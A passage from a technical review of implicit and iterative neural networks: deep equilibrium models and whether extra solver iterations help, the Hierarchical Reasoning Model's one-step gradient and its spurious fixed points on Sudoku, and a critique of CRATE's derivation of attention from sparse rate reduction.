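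A trained DEQ can also have a fixed point that is not the best answer to the task. Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023), in *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, asked whether a model performs better when its solver runs for longer than it did in training. In practice, training stops the solver after a fixed number of iterations N, so the loss depends on the state after N steps. If the parameters are flexible enough to make that state correct, no other number of steps can do better. Ramzi and colleagues call this "inner iterations overfitting".

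Suppose that training in the one-number example requires an output of 2 for the input 1, and that the solver is plain repetition from zero. Training can then set w to reach 2 exactly, whatever the number of steps:

| Steps in training | Trained w | Output as trained | After one more step | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 3 | 0.618 | 2 | 2.236 | 2.618 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 2 | 2.038 | 2.078 |
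| 10 | 0.500 | 2 | 2.001 | 2.002 |

The one-number energy example in the previous section worked the same way. Training with two steps removes the fixed point, while training with ten puts it so close to the target that further steps make almost no difference. Implicit differentiation would not prevent the mismatch at three or five steps, because once the output after N steps is correct, the error is zero and so is any gradient computed from it.

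Ramzi and colleagues prove a version of this for affine layers and a squared-error loss. In the simplest case, each solver step is

z ← z − η(Bz + Uθ + c)

where η is the step size, B, U and c are fixed, and training chooses θ. After N steps the state has the form z_N = E_N Uθ + r_N, where E_N and r_N depend on N but not on θ. Let ω be the target and ℓ(z) = ½‖z − ω‖² the loss. For any number of additional steps ΔN, the theorem states that

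ℓ(z_{N+ΔN}) − ℓ(z_N) ≥ −½‖(I − P_N)(r_N − ω)‖²

Here P_N projects onto the directions in which θ can move z_N. The right-hand side is the negative of the loss that remains after the best possible training with N steps, so further iterations can reduce the loss by at most that amount. If θ can move the state in every direction (overparametrization), training leaves no loss for further iterations to remove.

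With fewer parameters, improvement is possible. When U is random, the bound on the expected gain is proportional to the share of directions that θ cannot reach. For a state of 20 numbers, 15 parameters leave a quarter of the directions out of reach, and 20 parameters leave none. A second theorem shows that, in the overparametrized case, implicit differentiation and differentiation through the solver's steps lead to the same parameters.

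The theory leaves out the nonlinear layers and faster solvers of real DEQs, and it addresses training loss, whereas people care about performance on new data. The theory also requires an affine DEQ to have about as many parameters as the state size multiplied by the number of training examples. Ramzi and colleagues argue that large networks come close to this overparametrized case anyway, because they can nearly fit their training data. The DEQ they tested on ImageNet had about 90% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones.

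### More iterations on familiar tasks

To test the prediction, Ramzi and colleagues took trained DEQs and changed only the number of solver iterations at test time. The models classified ImageNet photographs, labelled each pixel in Cityscapes street scenes, predicted text from WikiText, and estimated motion between video frames (optical flow). Using fewer iterations than in training almost always reduced performance. With more iterations, performance levelled off even though the residual kept falling, so the solver was still getting closer to the fixed point without improving the results. On optical flow, performance instead fell slightly after a few extra iterations and improved after a very large number.

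A model that plateaus passes the continuation test, which doesn't require further improvement. By that standard, three of the four models did well, despite the term "overfitting". The results contradict a stronger claim by DEQ researchers, that users can get better answers by using more computation.

Meta-learning gave a different result, as the theory predicts. The outer training learns a set of initial weights, which the inner iterations adapt to each new task by gradient descent. One set of initial weights cannot suit every task perfectly, so some training loss remains. On a standard sine-fitting problem, the error on new tasks was lowest after many more inner steps than were used in training, but before convergence. When Ramzi and colleagues reduced the number of training tasks, the network could fit them more closely and gained less from additional steps.

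### Imaging models that stayed stable

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, had reported much more favourable results. They built DEQs from several optimization algorithms. For gradient descent, the layer is

f(z, x) = z + ηAᵀ(x − Az) − ηR(z)

where z is the image, x the measurement and A the matrix that describes the camera or scanner. R is a neural network that replaces the gradient of a regularizer. They compared these models with unrolled networks built from the same kind of layer.

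An unrolled network trained with ten iterations worked well only when run for about ten. Its image quality dropped sharply when it ran for longer, whereas the equilibrium models kept their quality over a wide range of iterations. On MRI scans with a quarter of the usual measurements, the equilibrium model based on proximal gradient descent reached 33.66 decibels, compared with 32.49 for its unrolled counterpart. Gilton and colleagues concluded that users of a deep equilibrium model can choose how much computation to use at test time.

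Ramzi and colleagues object that the two kinds of network had very different effective depths. The unrolled network was trained with ten plain iterations and the equilibrium model with about 50 accelerated ones. In the one-number example, the same difference in depth would make one model stable and the other unstable even if both were trained by the same method. They also point out that Gilton and colleagues' plots show equilibrium models getting worse when run for fewer iterations than in training, but don't show them improving when run for more.

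They therefore trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same solver and the same 18 iterations. On average over ten random seeds, the network trained by implicit differentiation was no more stable than the one trained by backpropagating through the solver's steps. On this evidence, depth is the more likely reason for the stability in imaging. Implicit differentiation still helps indirectly, because it uses little memory and so makes deep training practical.

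However, the comparison used small classifiers because training through every Broyden step takes so much memory. Gilton and colleagues also constrained how much each layer of R could amplify differences between its inputs, which makes convergence easier. Neither experiment isolates the effect of that constraint in imaging.

Their results with different solvers also complicate the promise that the model's answer doesn't depend on the solver. On the same MRI task, the proximal model reached 31.86 decibels with plain repetition, 33.66 with Anderson acceleration and 33.61 with Broyden's method. They changed the solver in training as well as at test time, so the trained layers differed. One trained layer might still give the same answer with all three solvers, but the choice of solver clearly influenced which layer training produced.

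More forward iterations do not always stabilize training. In *i-DEQ*, Clerc, Renaud and colleagues (2026) trained a standard DEQ on 100 MRI images, and training became unstable with both 100 and 200 iterations. A version with momentum in the solver remained stable and was two to five times as fast at test time, with similar image quality.

It is also unclear what the fixed point means, even when the network converges. The 2025 survey *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* illustrates a constrained imaging DEQ converging and an unconstrained one diverging, but states that the relationship between the fixed point and the solution of the underlying imaging problem needs further investigation. Gilton and colleagues' R, like the U-Nets in later MRI networks, need not be the gradient of any function. The model can then reach its fixed point exactly without minimizing an energy, so it would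 pass the continuation test even though the original optimization problem no longer exists.

### Path independence and harder problems

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, found that additional iterations helped a lot, but on problems harder than those in training. In one task, networks trained on mazes of 9 by 9 cells had to find the route through larger ones. Another task was to report, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Training used strings of 32 digits, and the tests included longer ones.

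Their explanation is path independence, meaning the network has the same long-run behaviour wherever the solver starts. The one-number layer is path independent when w is 0.5, because every starting value leads to 2. When w is 1, the layer adds x at each step, so the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran each network twice on the same input, once from the usual starting state and once from the final state for a different input. They then scored how closely the directions of the two resulting states agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. Networks with higher scores did better on hard problems when given many iterations. Low-scoring networks got worse with more iterations, even on problems of the size used in training.

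The score also predicted how easily a bad starting state could disrupt the network. On mazes of 13 by 13 cells, a network with a score of 0.32 had an accuracy of 87.12% from the usual starting state, but 0% when Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would make it fail. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze from both the usual and the adversarial starting states.

A correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also manipulated path independence directly. They retrained 12 networks on the string task, starting half of each training batch from random noise. This raised the path-independence scores and improved accuracy on both familiar and longer strings. Randomly varying the number of iterations had a similar effect, while penalizing agreement between final states lowered both the scores and accuracy.

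These findings are compatible with inner iterations overfitting because the test problems differ. On problems like those seen in training, the number of iterations used in training is enough to produce good answers, so further iterations have little left to correct. A larger maze has longer routes and can require more iterations than training used, in which case stopping at the training number leaves the answer unfinished. Ramzi and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers path-independent layers, so path independence alone does not make additional iterations useful on familiar problems.

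A result from Anil and colleagues further tests this explanation. Some networks trained with only five iterations and random starting states did poorly even on familiar strings, but became perfect after many more iterations. The training loss can reconcile this with Ramzi and colleagues' findings. Five iterations were evidently too few to solve the training problems, so more iterations could still reduce the loss.

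Path independence doesn't require convergence to a fixed point. One maze network settled into a cycle of states with plain fixed-point iteration (99.98% accuracy) and into a different cycle with Broyden's method (99.97%). The answers hardly depended on the solver, as intended in a DEQ, but the state never satisfied the equation that is supposed to define the output.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

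Convergence still varies widely between trained models in recent work. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, report that the number of solver iterations in a standard DEQ still rises sharply late in training, a problem that Bai and colleagues first noticed. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that successful solves took a median of 152.5 steps and a maximum of 890 in one model with a repeated layer, and a median of 114 and a maximum of 961 in another. The paper also distinguishes training at finite depths from training at the equilibrium, because the two losses optimize different predictions.

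Other models come much closer to the original promise. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) tested equilibrium models from six starting states for 100 iterations. The models kept their accuracy throughout, including a version without the architecture's guarantee of an equilibrium. A transformer trained with 20 repetitions of its layer eventually lost accuracy when run for longer. In *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025), Liu, Ding and colleagues report that solutions improved and then stabilized with more test-time iterations in image reconstruction, scientific computing, operations research and language-model reasoning. These gains conflict with Ramzi and colleagues' results only if the gains continue beyond the training depth on familiar problems.

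*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) avoids the mismatch between the equilibrium and the calculation that runs by using a solver whose steps can be reversed exactly. Training can therefore reconstruct earlier states without storing them and compute the exact gradient of the finite calculation. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 27.3 with two evaluations of the layer to 23.4 with eight and 23.2 with twelve, where it levelled off. The original DEQ needed 30 evaluations to reach 24.0. The method improves training, but its gradient is exact whether or not the finite calculation has reached a fixed point.

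A small residual can occur far from a fixed point, and even an exact fixed point can be the wrong answer. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) explains that a small residual implies closeness to a fixed point only where the layer brings nearby states closer together. In the one-number example, the distance to the fixed point is the residual divided by 1 − w, so a residual of 0.01 means a distance of 0.02 when w is 0.5 but 1 when w is 0.99.

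The fixed point can also be a state that the solver never had to compute. Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, studied small DEQs in which an ordinary network chose the solver's starting state and a decoder read both the solver's result and the original input. In all 18 runs on a task about paths through graphs, the solver returned its starting state almost unchanged, and bypassing the solver changed accuracy by 0.00 percentage points. When Singh retrained the model from noisy starting states, the solver returned the noise.

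The layer had become almost an identity function, for which nearly every state is a fixed point. Singh attributes this to the decoder's direct access to the input, which let it fit the training data without the layer having to learn anything. On a second task, logical inference, bypassing the solver changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points in four of five runs. In the fifth, the solver diverged, and accuracy rose when Singh replaced its output with zeros. These are one researcher's small models, and a simple two-layer network did about as well, so the results show that this failure can happen but not that it is common.

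Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could also remove the solver with little loss, but for a different reason. In their model, a large transformer proposes an answer and a smaller network refines it to a fixed point. During training, the proposals moved steadily closer to the fixed point, until the transformer had learned to do most of the solver's computation itself. In both cases the solver starts close to a fixed point, so we can tell only from the training history whether another part of the network took over the solver's computation or that computation never took place.

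## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a design that assumes convergence

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle-solving network from the company Sapient Intelligence, borrows the training theory of deep equilibrium models but lacks their solver, which measures how far the state is from a fixed point. HRM runs a set number of steps, and its training treats the result as a fixed point. It has no source objective to compare it with, so the weight and descent tests don't apply, but experimenters can check whether it converges as its training assumes.

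### Two modules at two speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with two states, z_L and z_H, and a four-layer transformer to update each. For a puzzle x, one cycle is

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

The low-level state z_L is meant to settle while z_H stays fixed, then start settling somewhere new after z_H updates. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence. They designed it because ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early, after which further steps barely change the state. They assign slow, abstract planning to the high-level module and fast, detailed computation to the low-level one, by analogy with the brain.

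In the experiments, T is 2 and each segment consists of two cycles. At the end of a segment, an output layer computes an answer from z_H. The next segment starts from the states the previous one ended with, up to a maximum of 16 segments. Training measures the error after every segment, which is called deep supervision, and a small extra output learns when to stop.

HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles per task. It solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, whose puzzles make a good conventional solver backtrack 22 times on average. It also solved 74.5% of Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 grid, and 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1, where each task is to infer a rule from a few example grids. Wang and colleagues also tested large language models of the time, which solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

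### The one-step gradient

To save memory, Wang and colleagues start from implicit differentiation, which requires the inverse of I − J, where J is the Jacobian. They write the inverse as the series I + J + J² + … and keep only the first term. The gradient then passes through just the last update of each module.

In the one-number layer wz + x from the previous section, with w = 0.5 and x = 1, the one-step gradient has the right sign but is 2 instead of the exact 4. With w = 0.9, the one-step gradient would be a tenth of the exact value. The approximation is good only if the Jacobian is small. Like implicit differentiation, it also assumes a fixed point.

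Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argues in *Less is More* that HRM is unlikely to reach a fixed point. A segment contains six module updates, and the gradient covers the last two. Before those two, z_L has had only one update to settle after z_H changed. Wang and colleagues support their assumption of convergence with a plot of how much the states change at each step, but it comes from a longer run, with seven cycles of seven steps. Even in that run, Jolicoeur-Martineau points out, the changes in z_H stay well above zero, and those in z_L approach zero only after many cycles. Later segments could bring the states closer to a fixed point, but because of early stopping, training on Sudoku-Extreme used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average.

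Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. Training backpropagates through a full cycle of six latent updates and one answer update, so the gradient does not depend on a fixed point. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. When Jolicoeur-Martineau restored the one-step gradient, accuracy fell to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. The one-step gradient therefore lowers accuracy, but failed convergence may not be the whole reason, since the full gradient also trains more of the computation directly.

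Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing TRM's recursion with a proper fixed-point solver. Training was slower and the results were worse, so she concluded that convergence "is not essential". Later models show that convergence need not hurt either. *FPRM*, a recursive model trained with a fixed-point solver, reached 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% on Maze-Hard. The model by Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, which refines a proposed answer to a fixed point, reached 91.4% and 93.1% on the same benchmarks.

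### Failing on puzzles that are almost solved

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption on a trained HRM. They treated a whole segment as one function, z ← F(z, x), and asked whether HRM keeps a correct answer after finding it. On Sudoku-Extreme, after HRM solves a test puzzle, the remaining segments do not change the answer. But those puzzles are as hard as the ones in training.

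Ren and Liu took completed Sudokus and blanked out a single row or a single cell. HRM kept a stable answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. In some cases it filled in the row correctly within two segments, then changed it to a wrong answer. More rarely, it never solved a puzzle with one empty cell. The architecture doesn't force HRM to copy the given digits into its answer, so it can overwrite them too.

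These failures are conclusive evidence that the state moved, because the answer can't change otherwise. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the state has settled, because the output layer picks the most likely digit for each cell, and the state can keep drifting without changing those digits.

Ren and Liu attribute the failure to the combination of the one-step gradient and the training data. Each segment learns separately to get from its starting state to the full solution, and the training puzzles are all extremely hard. A segment starts from a nearly finished grid only when an earlier segment happens to produce one, which is rare until late in training. HRM therefore gets little training in keeping a good answer unchanged.

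A comparison with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, supports this account. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that HRM is trained much like a diffusion model, since each segment learns to map an intermediate state directly to the final answer. This gives a reason to use the one-step gradient even without a fixed point. However, diffusion models train on every level of noise, whereas HRM trained mostly on the equivalent of the highest level.

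Based on this diagnosis, Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the hidden digits filled in. The retrained HRM no longer failed on simple puzzles or drifted away from correct answers. Its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so most of its errors on hard puzzles had another cause.

### Right and wrong fixed points

HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. But Ren and Liu found that on a single hard puzzle, the error drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average looks gradual because the sudden drops come at different segments for different puzzles.

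Two-dimensional plots of the states show four kinds of run. Some reach the solution in the first few segments. Others stay near one point for a while and then jump to the solution. Some failed runs wander or oscillate without settling, while others converge to a fixed point whose answer is wrong. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such states spurious fixed points.

Nothing in the equation z = F(z, x) rules them out, because it contains the puzzle and the state but not the solution. Consider the one-number update

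z ← (3z − z³)/2

which has attracting fixed points at 1 and −1. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94, and ends at 1. Starting from −0.2, it ends at −1. If the right answer is 1, the second run converges just as well as the first, and its residual also shrinks to zero. A check of convergence cannot tell them apart.

HRM behaved similarly on a puzzle that Ren and Liu examined closely. They started it from many points around two fixed points, one correct and one incorrect. Each fixed point attracted the states nearer to it, with a clear boundary between the two regions. HRM reached the solution within one or two segments when it started near the correct point, but stayed trapped for many segments or permanently when it started near the incorrect one. Its answer on such puzzles therefore depends on where it starts, so HRM is not path independent on them.

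Some of these traps cannot be attracting fixed points, because HRM is deterministic and could never leave such a point after settling there. When it lingers in a trap and then escapes, its updates must have become very small without reaching zero.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* separates the requirement that the iteration be able to reach a stable state from the requirement that this state decode to the correct solution. HRM's one-step gradient assumes that the iteration can reach a stable state. Only the training error favours stable states that decode correctly, and only on the puzzles and states that occur in training.

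### What the iteration could be minimizing

A wrong fixed point resembles a local minimum, where a descent method stops because every small move increases the objective. Ren and Liu argue that HRM does not descend on its training error, the mismatch between its answer and the true solution, because it has no access to the solution when it runs. Any function that its updates minimize must be computable from the puzzle and the current state, as the Lasso objective is for ISTA. A Sudoku has only one solution, so the puzzle determines the error in principle, but computing it would require solving the puzzle first.

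The measured error also doesn't behave as if HRM were minimizing it by descent. It stays flat for many segments on hard puzzles, and on some easy ones it rises after HRM has found the answer.

Ren and Liu suggest a candidate that needs no solution, the number of rule violations in the current grid:

E = Σ max(count − 1, 0)

The sum runs over every digit in every row, column and box, so a row with three 5s adds 2 to E. E is zero for any legal grid. For the puzzle with two competing fixed points, the wrong one appeared to be a shallow local minimum of E. Along a straight line from that point to the correct one, E rose slightly before falling to zero.

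Ren and Liu say it is premature to conclude that HRM optimizes E. The evidence comes from a two-dimensional slice of the states for one puzzle, and they chose E after training. E also ignores the given digits, so a legal grid that contradicts the puzzle would still score zero, the best possible value. A stronger test would track E from segment to segment over many puzzles.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) makes each update a gradient step on a learned energy. It also adds a training term that pushes correct predictions towards points where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent alone would not be enough, because a learned energy can also have minima at wrong answers.

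### Accuracy before and after the repairs

If HRM's answer depends on which fixed point it reaches first, trying again along a different path should help. Adding random noise to the state usually made HRM unstable, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead. They swapped the digits according to a random rule, such as turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3, which gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes as a new one. For mazes, they exchanged the start and the end. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in the later half of training. They then took a majority vote among the attempts that HRM's own stopping mechanism had halted.

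| Version of HRM | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Easier puzzles added in training | 59.9% | Not reported |
| Vote over ten saved versions | 64.2% | 92.1% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Both votes | 85.4% | Not reported separately |
| All methods combined | 96.9% | 93.3% |

Restoring stability adds 4.9 points on its own but 11.5 when combined with both votes. The votes account for most of the total gain on Sudoku. They leave each network's wrong fixed points unchanged, but they help because different attempts get stuck at different ones. In mazes, wrong fixed points are rare and most failures come from instability.

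*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives more direct evidence that changing the input can help. Its computer-assisted proofs show that a changed input can locally eliminate an incorrect attracting fixed point from a network with frozen weights.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, instead describe it as iterative refinement. Freezing z_H early in a Sudoku run lowered the accuracy of their HRM by 9.1 points, and freezing it later lowered it less. But these accuracies are averages over puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found that the average improves gradually. It can do so whether the model progresses steadily on every puzzle or improves suddenly at different times on different puzzles.

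### How much the hierarchy contributes

The two modules matter much less than the repeated segments. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, replaced the modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and matched it when both used a single segment. Increasing the number of segments from one to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and increasing it from one to eight doubled accuracy.

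Much of that benefit arises in training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Training with repeated segments had improved the weights, whether or not the iteration converged.

ARC Prize also found that HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. HRM receives an identifier for each task and must learn the matching rule in training, so it cannot attempt a task it has not trained on. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example grids of the tasks used for evaluation, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when other tasks were included. HRM's designers replied that supplying the examples as context had worked well on larger data sets, but identifiers did significantly better on the small ARC set.

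On Sudoku, Ge and colleagues removed the high-level module and doubled the depth of the low-level module. Accuracy was similar or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The modules also do not have fixed roles. Rodrigues and Kang found the evolving solution mainly in z_H for Sudoku, but the intermediate path mainly in z_L for mazes. They could read rule violations from either state with almost 90% accuracy, but erasing the directions that carried this information did no more damage than erasing random ones.

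In *HRM-Text*, HRM's designers (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defend the hierarchy on different tasks. They trained language models with HRM's two modules and with TRM's single shared network. With 0.6 billion parameters, the two scored almost the same on a set of mathematical word problems (78.39% and 78.47%), but HRM used half the training computation. With 1 billion, HRM reached 84.53%, while TRM became unstable and reached 67.63%, though with fewer repetitions. These results do not address the puzzle ablations.

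HRM-Text also changes the training shortcut. At first, the gradient covers the last two of eight module updates, as in the original HRM, and it is gradually extended to the last five during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues justify this schedule as a curriculum that starts with short dependencies and moves to longer ones. Their argument does not require the states to have reached a fixed point.

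## CRATE: a transformer derived from an objective

HRM's designers never stated an objective for its updates to minimize. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) started with an objective for a network's internal states and derived from it a layer that closely resembles a transformer layer. They call the network CRATE, short for coding rate reduction transformer, and describe it as "fully mathematically interpretable".

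A transformer represents its input as a set of tokens, each a list of numbers. For a photograph, each token starts as one small patch of the image. In every layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token separately. Yu and colleagues argue that we can understand both parts as steps of an optimization algorithm.

### The objective

Let Z be the matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each with d numbers. Each layer has K subspaces of dimension p, and the columns of a matrix Uₖ are perpendicular directions of length one that span subspace k. Sparse rate reduction is the quantity

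R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

and larger values are better. R is a coding rate, which estimates how much information it takes to store the tokens to a precision ε if they all come from one Gaussian distribution:

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ )

It is large when the tokens point in many different directions. The compression term Rᶜ projects the tokens onto each subspace and adds up the coding rates of the projections:

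Rᶜ(Z) = ½ Σₖ log det( I + γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) ), with γ = p/(Nε²)

Finally, ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of Z.

An example with two tokens of two numbers each is enough to show what every term does. Let the subspaces be the two coordinate axes and let ε² = 0.5, so γ is 1 and the constant in R is 2.

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 2 |
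| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 4 |

Making the tokens identical lowers R, so this term discourages a network from mapping everything to the same point. Tilting two identical tokens away from the axes raises Rᶜ, because they now take up space in both subspaces. The top and bottom rows have the same coding rates, and only the count of non-zero entries favours the top one.

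### From the objective to a layer

Yu and colleagues give each layer two jobs. It first lowers Rᶜ, and then makes the tokens sparser while trying to preserve R. The exact gradient of Rᶜ is

γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ ( I + γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )⁻¹

Computing a matrix inverse for every subspace is expensive, so they replace the inverse with the first two terms of its series, I − γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ). The product (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) contains the inner products between projected tokens, which measure their similarity. They then apply a softmax, which turns each token's similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, a gradient step of size κ becomes

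Z ← (1 − κγ)Z + κγ²A(Z), with A(Z) = Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax( (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )

A(Z) is a form of attention because it replaces each token with weighted averages of similar tokens. An ordinary transformer uses separate trained matrices to compute the similarities, the values to average and the output, whereas CRATE uses Uₖ for all three.

The gradient of R also contains an inverse, which Yu and colleagues avoid. They assume a square dictionary D with nearly perpendicular columns, so that rewriting the tokens in terms of D barely changes R. One ISTA step then moves the tokens towards a sparse, non-negative code. They acknowledge that this choice is heuristic. They also derive a similar step from R itself, but only for perpendicular tokens of length one, a condition they expect at the start of training.

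Apart from constants, the layer that they build is

Y = Z + A(Z), followed by Z ← ISTA(Y)

Training sets the subspaces and dictionaries to reduce classification error, and the loss does not include the sparse rate reduction. Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, so the layers do not share one fixed objective. The same is true of Hammernik and colleagues' MRI network.

### Measurements on trained networks

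Yu and colleagues trained CRATE to classify ImageNet photographs, then used 1,000 images to measure Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA step. Both fell at most layers, but the share of non-zero entries rose at the last layer, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. The network did not reduce the two quantities effectively before training, and did so much better afterward. They conclude that a trained CRATE does what its designers intended.

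The network was also reasonably accurate. It classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly with 22.8 million parameters, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22.1 million.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) repeat these claims in a textbook from the same research programme, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They present the derivation again and report that compression and sparsity improve at almost every layer "as predicted by theory". They also say that CRATE learns good features by optimizing the sparse rate reduction.

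### The missing term

The derived gradient step multiplies Z by 1 − κγ, but the layer leaves Z unscaled. Both the original paper and the textbook make this change without comment. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) shows that the change can reverse the direction of the step.

The problem already appears with a single token that is a single number z. With γ = 1, the compression term is ½ log(1 + z²) and its gradient is z/(1 + z²). The two-term series approximates this gradient by z − z³. The term z pulls the token towards zero, and −z³ corrects for pulling too hard. Dropping z leaves only the correction, which pushes the token outwards. For z = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1:

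| Gradient used | New z | Rᶜ |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Exact, z/(1 + z²) | 0.46 | 0.096 |
| Both terms, z − z³ | 0.4625 | 0.097 |
| Truncated, −z³ | 0.5125 | 0.117 |

Hu and colleagues tested the layer's attention step on its own in a 12-layer network with six random subspaces per layer. The input was 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each. They computed Rᶜ before and after every step, using the same subspaces both times. Rᶜ rose at every layer, but it fell when they used the exact gradient instead.

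Restoring the missing term did not fix the problem in this experiment, because a step that used both terms of the series, without the softmax, also raised Rᶜ. The series is accurate only for small tokens. In the one-number case at z = 2, the exact step leads to 1.96 but the two-term step leads to 2.6. Buchanan and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and add that the approximation gets worse as the number of tokens grows, even if each token is normalized. They use this to justify the softmax.

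Hu and colleagues' comparison leaves out the formula that Yu and colleagues actually derived, which has both the missing term and the softmax. A small example suggests that this formula can lower Rᶜ. With two one-number tokens, 1 and 0.5, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, it moves the tokens closer together, to 0.98 and 0.53, and Rᶜ falls slightly from 0.405 to 0.404. Without that term, the tokens move to 1.08 and 0.58, and Rᶜ rises to 0.459.

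However, Hu and colleagues set both κ and γ to 1 in their trained networks, and with those values that formula would not give the familiar transformer layer. The factor 1 − κγ would be zero, removing the skip connection that carries the old tokens past the attention step.

The 12-layer test probably also exaggerates the effect on a real network. If the entries of the random tokens have variance 1, each token is far more similar to itself than to any other. Attention then returns almost the same token, and adding it to Z roughly doubles Z. Much of the rise in Rᶜ would come from this growth in size. The trained networks normalize the tokens before each operation, so a uniform doubling would not reach the ISTA step.

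### Why compression can still improve across layers

Rᶜ can fall from layer to layer even if every attention step raises it, because each layer also contains an ISTA step. Suppose the one-number token starts at 0.5 and the truncated attention step raises it to 0.5125. If the ISTA step then subtracts 0.1, the next layer receives 0.4125, and its attention step raises this to 0.4195. Rᶜ measured after each attention step would fall from 0.117 to 0.081, and the attention steps would appear to compress the tokens.

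Yu and colleagues measured at these points, so their curves show the combined effect of attention and ISTA. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ISTA step's non-linear function, which sets negative values to zero, contributes to the compression, but they leave testing this to future work.

As Hu and colleagues point out, CRATE in practice also departs from its derivation by replacing the output matrices Uₖ with a free matrix W. Training could set W to the negative of the derived matrix, which would reverse the sign of the attention step, or to something unrelated to the subspaces. The sign error is therefore certain only in the version without W, which Hu and colleagues call CRATE-C (for conceptual).

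So CRATE fails the weight test even before training. No step size makes its attention step an exact gradient step on Rᶜ, and the free W removes the remaining link between the output and the subspaces. The layer-by-layer curves are a partial descent test of the whole network. Measuring Rᶜ immediately before and after each trained attention step, using the same subspaces both times, would show whether attention itself compresses.

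### The full objective during training

Hu and colleagues also trained complete networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes instead of 10. They tracked the negative of the whole objective,

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z), with λ = 0.1

so lower values are better. In untrained networks with 12 layers, this measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the rest. It did so for CRATE and for three variants, including CRATE-C, although the attention step of CRATE-C raises Rᶜ in isolation.

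Training raised the measure at every layer of every network, except in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses its tokens so much that it discards useful information, and that training undoes some of that compression to improve classification.

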